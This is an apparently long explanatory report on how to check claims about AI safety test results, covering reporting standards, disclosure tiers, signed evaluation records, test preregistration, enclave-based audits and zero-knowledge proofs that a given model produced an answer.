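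STREAM measures only reporting. A developer that never checked its automated grader against people can earn a full point by briefly explaining why. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a report could meet the standard even if its tests were badly flawed, as long as outsiders could see the flaws. They warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe, and say it is insufficient for red-teaming. A reader of a red-teaming report would also want to know how many attempts the attacker made at each goal and whether the attacks adapted to the model.

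### How far practice falls short

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three model reports from spring 2025, chosen partly because they were among the most detailed available. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, resolved disagreements as a group, and invited the companies to comment. The report on OpenAI's o3 covered 11 of 20 applicable items at least in part for one test, and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 covered at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. All three scorers had helped write STREAM, which was published after the reports.

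At least one report gave at least part of the information for 16 of the 23 items compared, so the companies could have improved their reports a good deal by copying each other. No report contained an example question, full details of how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or a description of what findings would have disproved its conclusions.

Missing context can make a score look less worrying. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the comparison, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one of the tests, so that result may overstate how well the model did against them.

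*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The drop from 2024 is partly due to a stricter index. According to the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team tightened the criteria for several indicators and scored four companies for the first time. Even so, seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse. The latest edition on that page is from December 2025.

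Most of the indicators behind the average score of 40 concern other matters, such as water use or the pay of data workers, so the average is not a grade for safety testing. Three indicators cover whether a company publishes the code and prompts that outsiders would need to reproduce its evaluations of capabilities, risks and safeguards. Wan and colleagues found that companies run a wide range of tests on their main models but often disclose too little for outsiders to reproduce them.

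### Re-running a sample

Records help only if someone uses them to repeat tests, and repeating every test would be expensive. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding tests of agents, failed attempts and human labelling. An organisation that runs a catalogue of scores could pay an independent team to re-run a random sample, say 2% of the scores submitted. Re-running 2% of the scores in that database would cost between $2,000 and $20,000 if the sampled tests were of typical cost.

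Out of 1,000 submissions, the team would re-run 20. If a tenth of all submissions were wrong, the sample would include at least one of them about 88% of the time, so sampling is a good way to discover a widespread problem. It is much less useful for checking a particular score, which has only a 2% chance of being selected. If a vendor inflated 50 scores, the team would have about a 64% chance of re-running at least one, so the deterrent would depend on the penalty. Even if all 20 re-runs agreed with the originals, up to 15% of the submissions could still be wrong, by the rule of three.

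The catalogue would have to draw the sample after vendors had made their submissions, or they could take care only over the tests they knew someone would check. It would also have to require complete records from everyone. Raza and colleagues want each result to include an evidence package that records how the model generated its answers. Their protocol would also specify the exact version of each dataset and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The version and hash would at least let the team be sure it was using the same questions.

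### Limiting the claim to the evidence

In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed tying the strength of a safety claim to how much of its evidence other people can inspect. Their proposal concerns papers about highly capable models at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

Authors would begin with a claim inventory, a list of every safety claim in the paper. For each claim, they would name the evidence a reader needs to evaluate it, state what remains uncertain and request a level of disclosure. They would also state which version of the model they tested, whether they tested it in a laboratory or in live use, and what software surrounded it. If this scope statement is missing or vague, the claim counts as limited, however much else they disclose.

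There are three tiers of disclosure:

- **Public.** This is the default. Authors release the prompts, code, grading rules and model version, so that others can re-run the test.
- **Controlled.** If publication would create a real danger, a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the material. The public gets a summary, the reasons for any redactions and a statement of what the reviewers examined.
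- **Restricted.** If not even a confidential panel may see the evidence, authors explain why and weaken the claim. They can mention the result as context, but can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

Reviewers could challenge the choice of tier. If authors refused to accept a change, the published paper would carry the label "Restricted Claim".

The proposal gives an invented example. A team claims that its model's ability to help with weapons of mass destruction stays below a danger threshold, and offers 2,400 secret prompts as evidence under the controlled tier. It also reports that refusals on a public set of prompts rose from 71% to 94%, which anyone can check. The team mentions 90 days of monitoring without signs of growing trouble, but only as context, because nobody may inspect those records. The panel finds the claim about weapons adequately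 supported within its scope, but notes that the automated grader disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample of 200 prompts. At that rate, about 190 of the 2,400 verdicts would be in doubt, which could change the conclusion if the result were close to the threshold.

Vishwarupe and colleagues expect five to seven panel reviewers to spend 40 to 60 hours on each submission, and would start with at most five papers per conference. They answer the objection that companies would publish elsewhere by arguing that companies value the standing that peer review confers. The objection still has some force, since developers already release their system cards without peer review, and NeurIPS has no power over a card or a catalogue entry. A buyer can still apply the rule without a conference, by asking who, apart from vendor V, has seen the evidence for V's 2%.

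### Tests that have to stay secret

Publishing a test can do harm, because other attackers can copy a working attack and readers may learn something from detailed questions about weapons. Published questions also get into training data, which spoils the test. The Canadian AI Safety Institute favours openness by default but would withhold dangerous datasets, attack methods and some of the test questions from the public. Developers take a similar position on tests for biological risks. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, separates information to publish from information to share only with trusted experts and information to keep private.

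Controlled review reduces the danger to the public from publishing sensitive details of a test. STREAM also allows this kind of review. A developer can show a sensitive detail to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The Canadian AI Safety Institute would still have testers explain publicly how they built and validated a secret dataset, perhaps with made-up examples. Controlled review depends on reviewers who are competent, independent and discreet. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that few people are qualified and that some of them have ties to the companies under review.

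A tester can detect leaks into training data by publishing some of the questions and holding back the rest. If the two parts are equally hard and a model does much better on the published part, it has probably trained on those questions or close copies. How much to hold back is an open question, but the Canadian AI Safety Institute thinks the share must be large, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training. Even unpublished questions don't stay secret indefinitely. Anyone who tests a model through its developer's own service sends the questions to the developer's computers, so the tester needs an agreement that the developer will not keep them.

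Secrecy also means that a tester could swap out awkward questions after seeing the results. To guard against this, the tester can publish a hash of the secret file before the test. A reviewer who later receives the file hashes it again, and if the two hashes match, the file has not changed. The tester can also publish a separate hash for each prompt. After the test, an outsider picks a few prompts at random for the tester to reveal, and anyone can check them against the published hashes. An attacker could work out a short prompt by hashing likely wordings and looking for a match, so the tester should add a long random string to each prompt before hashing it.

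A tester could still publish hashes for ten test sets and report only the best score, so a reader who finds ten hashes and one score should ask about the other nine test sets.

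## What a signed evaluation record proves

A matching hash shows that a file has not changed, but not who produced it. A signed evaluation record is a file that describes a test and its result, with a digital signature that shows who issued it and that nobody has altered it since. If vendor V's "attack success rate 2%" came with such a record, a deployer could confirm that V had issued the figure and that the catalogue had copied it correctly.

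### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

SHA-256, the usual hash function for this purpose, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, and nobody has yet found two different files that produce the same string. This lets V refer to gigabytes of test logs in a single line.

To sign a record, V first creates two linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. V's software calculates a signature from the private key and the record, and anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the record. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly forge a signature that passes this check.

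The check depends on having the issuer's real public key. A forger could write "Vendor V" in a false record, sign it with a new private key and enclose the matching public key. Chueayen (2026), in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, therefore tells readers to obtain the issuer's key separately. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet.

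The date in a record is also only the signer's claim. For independent evidence, V can send the record's hash to a timestamp authority, an outside service that signs the hash together with the current time. This proves that the record existed by then, though V might have written it much earlier.

### Public logs

A public append-only log makes it hard to withdraw or replace a record quietly, because the operator can add entries but can't change or remove them without leaving evidence. Web browsers already rely on such logs to catch falsely issued website certificates.

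The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, is left. For four entries with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$, the root is, in simplified form,

$$R = H\big(H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2)\,\|\,H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4)\big)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two strings. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies $h_4$ and $H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2)$. The reader hashes the entry, recalculates $R$ and compares it with the root that the operator has signed. The proof stays short as the log grows, and a log with a million entries needs only about 20 hashes. If the operator showed one customer a different history from another's, the two customers would hold different roots for a log of the same length and could discover this by comparing them.

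In June 2026, the IETF published a general standard for logs of this kind, from its working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues) describes a service that accepts signed statements about any product. The service checks the signature, checks the statement against its published admission rules, adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt. Anyone can check the receipt later without contacting the service.

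### Building a record for vendor V

Suppose V tested a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public. V hashes the weights, test set, test code and logs, then writes a statement that links those hashes to the result.

In-toto, an open-source project, provides a common format for such statements. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a type, one or more subjects (the files it is about), and a "predicate", which holds whatever the issuer wants to state about them. V's statement could look like this:

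```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    {
      "name": "model-m-weights",
      "digest": { "sha256": "4e1f…c2" }
    }
  ],
  "predicateType": "Example safety score v1",
  "predicate": {
    "tester": "Vendor V",
    "testFinished": "2026-03-12",
    "successes": 20,
    "attempts": 1000,
    "attackSuccessRate": 0.02,
    "temperature": 0.7,
    "safeguards": "none",
    "testSet":  { "sha256": "b07c…91" },
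    "testCode": { "sha256": "0d5a…7e" },
    "logs":     { "sha256": "a913…44" }
  }
}
```

Real statements have full-length hashes, and web addresses in the two type fields. The predicate type here is invented. In-toto's existing type for test results has fields for an overall result, the configuration, and lists of passed and failed tests, but none for a rate. The test set's hash belongs in the predicate because in-toto matches subjects by hash alone. If V listed the test set as a second subject, the record would also count as a statement about the test set.

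V then puts the statement in an envelope. The usual one is DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope), and JFrog's *Evidence Envelope*, documentation from a company that sells tools for distributing software, shows the layout:

```json
{
  "payload": "eyJfdHlwZSI6…",
  "payloadType": "application/vnd.in-toto+json",
  "signatures": [
    { "keyid": "vendor-v-2026", "sig": "MEUCIQ…" }
  ]
}
```

The payload is the statement in an encoding that survives copying between systems. According to Sigstore's *package dsse*, the signature covers the payload and its type, each preceded by its length. If V's statement were 600 bytes long, the signed text would begin

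`DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 600`

and continue with the statement itself. Signing the type stops an attacker from passing off one kind of signed file as another. The signature doesn't cover the key's name, so anyone could change "vendor-v-2026" to something else without breaking it. JFrog calls its signed evidence "tamper-proof", but "tamper-evident" would be more accurate. Anyone can edit the file, and the edit makes the check fail.

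V could sign with a key that it keeps secret for years or use Sigstore, an open-source signing project. With Sigstore, an employee or automated process logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that ties a temporary key to that account for a few minutes. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, then records the signature. To use a SCITT log instead, V would need a different envelope, COSE, but could keep the same in-toto statement inside. If the statement is confidential, V can register just its hash.

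### Checking the record

A deployer who receives V's record would work through these steps:

1. Obtain V's public key, or the name of the account V signs with, from V's website or contract.
2. Check the signature against that key or account.
3. Check the log's receipt and note when the record entered the log.
4. Hash the model weights in use, and any test files V has shared, and compare the results with the hashes in the record.
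5. Read the configuration and compare it with the planned one.
6. Search the log for later statements by V about the same model.

Software can do most of this, but a careless instruction can weaken the second step. insidellms' *Verifiable Evaluation*, the guide to an open-source testing tool, shows how to restrict whose signatures the tool accepts, but its example names only GitHub's login service. If the tool checks nothing else, anyone who can run a job on GitHub could produce a record that passes, so the deployer should also name V's account.

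In the fourth step, the deployer should accept only a strong hash function. In-toto treats two sets of hashes as matching if any one hash matches, and people have long been able to construct different files with the same hash under older functions such as MD5. A compressed copy of the model will fail this step even if it was made from the same weights. This is useful because compression can change behaviour and V did not test that copy.

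Birkholz and colleagues advise issuers who learn of a change to register a new statement about the same product. The old receipt remains valid, so a deployer who checks only the file a seller supplied could miss V's correction.

None of these steps checks whether the reported score is correct. The software that in-toto publishes rejects a statement that lacks a subject, a hash or a predicate, but it would accept a well-formed statement that reports a false score of 2%.

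### Who signs results, and what "verified" means

Signed results are still uncommon. *Beyond Training* found none at three large providers and says that cryptographically attestable results still require research. Ordinary signatures need no further research, and some smaller testing tools already describe them in their documentation.

Akka sells software for building AI agents. According to its *Signed evidence*, every run of its red-teaming tool produces a signed record, in the form of an in-toto statement in a DSSE envelope. The record includes the outcome of every attempt, the attack styles, the versions of the dataset and graders, and a hash of the final report. Akka describes it as proof that the run happened. However, the customer's build system signs the record with the same key it uses for the customer's own software releases. "Verified" therefore means that the customer's system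 signed the file and nobody has changed it since. If the customer sells the agent it tested, a buyer still has to trust the seller about the result.

Insidellms has separate commands to create, sign and verify records of a test run. Here "verified" means that the signatures are valid and, if the user restricts who can sign, that they come from a permitted identity. Both guides are evidence that the features exist, but not that they work reliably. Some other tools don't have these features yet. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed common format for testing agents, acknowledges that anyone who handles its reports could edit them, and lists hashes and signatures as planned work.

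A valid signature on a model's weights file means that the file is the one its publisher released. The signature is not evidence that anybody tested the model, though a deployer can use the signed file's hash to find test records about the same weights. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, notes that Sigstore's model signing covers stored files but not the answers a running model produces.

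A "verified" mark in a catalogue could mean that the operator checked a signature, confirmed the submitter's identity or re-ran the test. Only a re-run checks the score. Other labels may simply repeat the submitter's claims. *Evaluation Cards*, for example, labels a test as run by the developer or a third party based on what the source reported about itself. A second party's result might expose an error, but 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs in that database had results from only one party. At the public registry of falsify, an Estonian project, anyone can get a badge by pasting in a test plan, without an account. A deployer who can't find the catalogue's definition of "verified" has no reason to assume that the operator re-ran the test.

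### What a valid signature leaves open

Birkholz and colleagues state that issuers can register false statements, by mistake or on purpose. Without ever running the test, V could invent 1,000 answers, hash them, write "20 successes", and sign and log the statement, and every signature and receipt would be valid. V could just as easily sign the result of a trivial test. The tester in the earlier example, who ran five tests and published the best, could sign that one and delete the others.

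Chueayen lists similar gaps for signed records of AI decisions. Adapted to test scores, they are:

| What the signature leaves open | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| When the record existed | An outside timestamp or log entry |
| Whether the named model ran | Remote attestation or a mathematical proof |
| Whether the tester left out worse runs | A record that the tester does not control |
| Whether the test was demanding | Expert judgement of the test itself |
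| Whether a thief signed the record | Log times and a notice that the key is no longer valid |

Signing still prevents V from later denying that it issued the 2%. If the record is also entered in a log, V risks detection if it replaces the figure or gives two customers conflicting records. If V has committed to a hash of its evaluation logs, an investigator can demand those exact logs and regrade them. Birkholz and colleagues expect this exposure to make reputable issuers check their statements carefully before signing. That seems plausible where someone examines the log of signed records and a false statement would lose the issuer business, but the standard doesn't ensure either condition.

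### Registering tests in advance

Medicine has long had a problem with unreported trials, and most countries now require drug companies to register a trial's methods before it begins. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a similar procedure for AI. Testers would submit a plan to a time-stamped repository before collecting data, then add a final report explaining any departures from the plan. The paper notes that recent system cards contain very little information about whether developers ran benchmarks they did not report.

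Before each test, V would register a plan listing the model, the test set's hash, the number of attempts, the grader and the scoring formula. Afterwards, it would register a result that refers to the plan. Suppose V registers five tests of 100 prompts each and gets 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 successes. If V publishes only the first result, anyone can see four plans without results. If V publishes all five, a reader can pool them and get 25 successes in 500 attempts, or 5%.

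This works only if V has to register every test under its own name. Falsify also offers sealed registration, which publishes a hash and timestamps but not the plan. That protects confidential plans, but if V abandoned one, a reader might not be able to connect it with V. Someone also has to enforce the rule. For instance, the operators of a catalogue could reject unregistered results and set a deadline for submitting missing ones. Otherwise V could leave its bad tests out of the log.

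V could also run a test first and register the "plan" afterwards. A timestamp can't rule this out, because it proves when the plan existed but not when the test began. Carro and colleagues suggest public review of plans, since a reviewer may ask for changes that can't be made to a finished test. Another safeguard is to choose the prompts after registration, using a random number that nobody could have known beforehand. V might still try several configurations in private and register only the most promising. When V tests a hosted model, the developer's usage records could reveal the extra attempts, if the developer is willing to share them.

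falsify has built a working format for registering the pass mark, called PRML. The tester records the metric, the threshold, the dataset's hash and the random seed, and the software hashes the file. If someone later lowers the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80, the hash changes and the check reports tampering. The registry can add an outside timestamp and an entry in Rekor. falsify's *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs* gives a safety example, a plan requiring a model to refuse at least 95% of 500 prompts from HarmBench. The sample hash printed beside it begins e3b0c44298fc1c14, as does the SHA-256 hash of an empty file. It is presumably a placeholder, but it shows how little a reader can learn from a hash without the file behind it.

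In October 2026, falsify registered six pass marks for a test of a text watermark, then reported that 8 of 12 outcomes met them. Few outsiders seem to have taken part so far. Falsify had also registered a goal of attracting three outside contributors within two weeks, and got none. By its own account, nobody has yet written an independent version of the software. IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page lists a September 2026 proposal for recording PRML plans in SCITT logs, among 39 related documents, but the IETF does not endorse the Internet-Drafts listed there.

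Registration appears to be rare in AI testing generally. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a link to an advance plan, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks in the database. The database's sources may never have collected such links, so the empty fields don't prove that nobody registers plans. Carro and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has said it registers plans. Falsify examined 29 case studies from a Singapore government testing programme and found that a reader could work out what counted as a good result in only three. Falsify sells services that address this problem, but it has published its classification of each case so that others can dispute it.

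### Stolen keys and revocation

A thief who has V's private key can sign false records with any date, and they will pass the signature check. Chueayen notes that deployers can't separate V's earlier records from the thief's by signature alone, but log times can help. If V announces that the theft happened on 1 June, deployers can keep relying on records that entered the log before that date and reject later ones. This works only if V knows when the theft happened, and many victims find out late.

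V can also watch the log for records in its name that it did not issue. A thief could avoid notice by sending a deployer a forged record without logging it. Birkholz and colleagues therefore advise readers not to accept a signed statement without a receipt from a log they trust.

Deployers also need to hear about the theft, but the SCITT standard leaves it to others to decide how to revoke, or cancel, a key. Sharif's draft would have AI providers remove a stolen key from their public list and post a signed notice. Users would then reject everything signed with that key. If this rule were applied to test records, it would also invalidate honest ones, and V would have to sign them again. Sharif would replace the keys that sign a model's answers at least monthly, which limits the damage from each theft. Sigstore's temporary keys limit the damage further, but a thief who takes over V's signing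 account can obtain new ones.

### Models whose weights the signer cannot hash

Many of the most widely used models are available only through the developer's service, or API. V can send prompts to such a model and store its answers, but it can't hash the weights because it never has them. Since in-toto requires a hash for every subject, V could instead hash a short description of the model's name, version, settings and test date. The record would be valid, but the hash would identify the description rather than the model.

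Existing tools have the same gap. Akka records the model's name and a build identifier, and falsify's HarmBench example identifies the model as "claude-3.5-sonnet@2025-10-01". If the developer changed the weights behind that name, the record would look the same.

Sharif's draft, which expired in October 2026, proposed that the developer hash the model's weights and sign every answer together with that hash and a hash of the request. V could keep the signed answers in its logs, and a deployer could compare the weights hash in them with the one in its own answers. Matching hashes would show that the developer claimed to be running the same model in both cases, and neither V nor the deployer would need to see the weights. Sharif wrote in March 2026 that no production system signed individual answers in this way. Even if one did, a dishonest developer could switch to a cheaper model and keep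 attaching the old hash. Ruling that out would take evidence from the hardware that runs the model, or a mathematical proof of the computation.

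## Proving which model was tested and which one is running

When vendor V tests a model through a developer's service, the developer decides which model answers. It could give V a carefully guarded model and give its customers a cheaper one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trick, "fairwashing", in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and gives users a biased one.

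Customers can also get a different model when the provider doesn't intend to deceive them. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a busy provider may send some requests to another version. It may also store the model's weights less precisely (quantisation) to save memory and money. V's 2% would still be an authentic score, but the deployer wouldn't be receiving the model that earned it.

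A deployer who runs the model on its own machines can hash the weights and compare the hash with V's record. When another company runs the model, the deployer needs evidence from the hardware, a mathematical proof, or a way to test the service from outside.

### Testing inside an enclave

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a processor that isolates a computation from the machine's owner. It encrypts its memory, and the chip can sign a statement about which software it has loaded (remote attestation). Schnabl and colleagues designed their Attestable Audits protocol for a developer who won't reveal the weights, an auditor who won't reveal the test questions, and a computer that belongs to someone else. It works as follows:

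1. The enclave starts from a public software image and creates a pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a measurement of the image together with the public key.
2. The developer and the auditor check that signature and compare the measurement with the image they expect. The developer then encrypts the weights, and the auditor encrypts the test code and questions, so that only this enclave can read them.
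3. The enclave decrypts and hashes everything. It runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area from which neither party's code can interfere with the measurements.
4. The test code produces a single result. The chip signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and the enclave sends the statement to a public log.
5. To serve customers, a new enclave fetches that statement and hashes the weights that the developer loads. If the hash differs from the audited one, the enclave stops.
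6. A user checks the new enclave's attestation and sends an encrypted prompt. The answer comes back with a signed statement that links the model, the audit result, the prompt and the answer.

A user who receives a harmful answer can show this last statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. The protocol also keeps the questions secret from the developer, which a test through the developer's ordinary service can't guarantee.

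An optional preparation step weakens the link between the audit and the product. Some enclaves have too little memory for a large model, so the protocol lets an enclave compress the model and sign the hashes of both versions. The developer can then serve the full model and present the audit of the compressed one as an approximation. The signature proves that the compressed version was made from the full model, but not that the two behave alike.

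Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The model has 8 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. They compressed it to four bits per parameter and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. For comparison, they ran the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs language models. Speed and cost are measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

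| | Compressed model in the enclave | Uncompressed model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference summaries (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The two toxicity rates correspond to 12 and 13 toxic answers out of 500 prompts, which is not evidence of a difference in safety. The gap on the knowledge test is larger than chance would usually produce, so a customer who received the uncompressed model would get a measurably different model from the one audited.

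The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure matches a run on an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave's own figures work out at about 48 times. Using an ordinary processor therefore raised the cost by a larger factor than adding the enclave, which only about doubled it. Newer GPUs have built-in enclaves. When Cai and colleagues ran a similar model on one of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, switching the enclave on reduced total output by 15% with a single request and by less than 3% with 64 requests at once. Cost is therefore a weak objection to using enclaves for models that fit on one GPU. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues noted that these enclaves could not yet span several GPUs, as the largest models require.

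### Attacks on enclaves

Enclaves have a record of security failures. Schnabl and colleagues cite three published attacks:

- CipherLeaks (2021) extracted secrets from AMD's enclaves by observing their encrypted memory.
- Heckler (2024) broke into protected virtual machines with malicious interrupts, signals that make a processor pause its current work.
- BadRAM (2025) made two memory addresses point to the same physical memory, which let an attacker get round the enclave's protection.

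The chip's signed measurement covers its firmware and the software image, so users can refuse attestations from versions with a known flaw, but not from versions with a flaw that nobody has reported yet. Physical attacks are also a problem, because Nvidia's stated protections for the H100 exclude sophisticated ones, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. A developer with its own data centre has physical access to the machines and might gain from a forged result, so its attestations deserve less trust than those from a machine that an unrelated company controls. Even an unrelated company may have two roles, as Amazon does by both designing the Nitro hardware and renting out the computers.

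An audit could run separately on several makers' hardware, so that each user can rely on the maker they trust. But the developer and the auditor would face more risk, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose the weights and the questions.

Schnabl and colleagues also exclude attacks that only block messages from their analysis. A developer that controls the network might therefore stop a bad result from reaching the log and ask for another audit. The auditor would probably notice, because it has to supply the test again, but a customer reading the log would not.

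### Proving the computation

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing anything else about its secret inputs, in this case the model's weights. The proof relies on mathematics rather than a chip, so it doesn't matter who owns the machine.

In 2024, South and colleagues published an early scheme for proving evaluation results. The developer first converts the model into a circuit, a fixed list of simple arithmetic operations, and generates a proving key $pk$ and a verification key. It then runs the test in the usual way and saves each input $x$ with the model's output $y$. For each pair, it calculates a proof

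$$\text{Prove}(pk, W, x, y) \rightarrow \pi$$

where $W$ stands for the secret weights. The proof $\pi$ comes with the hash of the weights, $H(W)$. Anyone with the verification key can confirm that weights with this hash turn $x$ into $y$. Finally, the developer bundles the proofs. If they all have the same hash, a single model produced all the answers.

If the developer publishes the answers in the bundle, outsiders can recalculate the score and look for problems the developer didn't report. South and colleagues mention face recognition, where a system can score well overall but much worse for some groups. A developer that fears someone will train a copycat model on the answers can instead prove the calculation of the score and publish only the total. This is simple for multiple-choice questions, but in red-teaming the grader is often another large model, and the developer would have to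 prove the grader's work as well.

Once the model is in use, the provider can prove each new answer in the same way. South and colleagues suggest avoiding delays by sending the answer immediately and the proof later, a strategy they call "predict, then prove". An alternative that takes less computation is to let customers challenge particular answers. The provider must then prove that weights with the same hash could have produced them.

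Each proof covers one answer, but random challenges can expose a wider pattern. If a provider substitutes another model for a share $s$ of its answers, the chance that $m$ random challenges include at least one substituted answer is

$$1-(1-s)^m$$

If a provider uses the wrong model for 10% of its answers, a customer who challenges thirty answers has about a 96% chance of catching at least one of them. The customer has to choose which answers to challenge, and do so only after receiving them, because otherwise the provider could use the right model just for those answers.

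South and colleagues demonstrated the scheme on small models, including nanoGPT, an imitation of OpenAI's GPT-2. Generating proofs for language models is slow because every token needs its own proof, although several computers can work in parallel.

### How fast proofs have become

Until recently, producing a proof took far longer than producing the answer. Anchuri and colleagues cite a system, zkLLM, that needed about 15 minutes for one proof with a model of up to 13 billion parameters. As late as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described the best proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model to get an answer.

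*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved whole answers at about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, and 86 a minute for Google's Gemma 3. Checking took 1 to 3.7 seconds. At the Gemma 3 speed, proving a 500-token answer would take about six minutes. DeepProve reached up to 1,855 tokens a minute by splitting the work between several machines.

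The largest advance came in November 2026, when Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one exact set of weights. It can then prove that those weights produced a given answer. Anthropic wants such proofs to help regulators, customers and developers. Developers could use them to detect tampering with their own servers.

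Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. The prover does work only for the parameters in use, which is one reason for its speed. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these figures:

| Step | Time or size |
|---|---|
| Making the commitment | About 39 minutes, for roughly 16 million requests |
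| Proving answers on one H100 | About 110 tokens per second |
| One proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Cost compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times per GPU, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

The speed of 110 tokens per second applies to a batch of 24 requests. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that a single request runs at about 17 tokens per second, so a full-length request takes about a minute.

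These speeds make it practical to prove a whole safety test. If each of V's 1,000 attempts used 1,024 tokens, one H100 could prove them all in about two and a half hours. The proofs would take up about 19 GB, and checking them one after another would take less than five hours. Proving every answer to every customer would take far too much computation, but proving one answer in a thousand would add only 7% to 9% to a provider's GPU time. This would give customers the random challenges that South and colleagues proposed, for a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2.

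FlashProve is still a prototype, and Razzaq reports a limit of 1,024 tokens per request. That is enough for a chatbot's answer to a short harmful question, but too little for most tests of agents, because agents read web pages and the output of software tools. The proof also covers only the model's answer, so a reader still has to check the grader's verdict.

The software could contain errors too. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound. The team also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and a faster one in C++ for daily use, and the two agreed on every test proof. However, Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so people still need to compare them by hand.

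Anthropic has published the code, so outsiders can look for such errors and repeat the speed tests. The company Attestable reported in 2026 that it could prove 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one H100. As of 12 August, noze had found nothing public that would let anyone repeat that measurement or check whether the proofs were sound.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) raises a more basic objection. FlashProve proves a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, but the software that serves customers uses floating-point numbers and rounds at every step. The two versions can give different results over long texts, or when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely. An honest provider might then be unable to prove an answer it gave. Song is promoting a rival design, but the objection matters for anyone who would treat a failed challenge as evidence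 of cheating.

### Cheaper proofs with weaker guarantees

A provider can cut the cost by proving only a sample of the computation. In the method of Anchuri and colleagues, the server commits to every number that the model calculated on the way to its answer. The customer picks one output number at random and checks it against the numbers that fed into it:

$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}a_i\Big)$$

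Here $a_j$ is the number being checked, the $a_i$ are its inputs, the $w_{ij}$ are the committed weights and $\phi$ is a fixed function. The customer then picks one of those inputs at random, checks it the same way, and repeats this until reaching the prompt. Checking isolated numbers would be less effective, because two models given the same prompt often differ noticeably only in the later layers.

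This reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds. In experiments that included Llama 2 7B, the check caught every substitution of a model with very different behaviour, as well as several deliberate forgeries. However, the method reveals some of the model's internal numbers and guarantees only that the server did not use a *substantially* different model. That may not be enough for a safety score. A developer could retrain a model slightly so that it refuses fewer requests but otherwise behaves almost the same, and nobody has shown that the check would catch this.

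Song's design also samples the computation, but it hides the weights and works with the floating-point numbers the service actually uses. By default, it tolerates errors in just under half the computation, or just under half the words. Song argues that this is enough because the usual ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, affect nearly all the computation. Lowering the tolerance to 10% would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. Song also says the system may not catch small changes to the output. This is a serious gap for safety, because a few words can turn a refusal into compliance.

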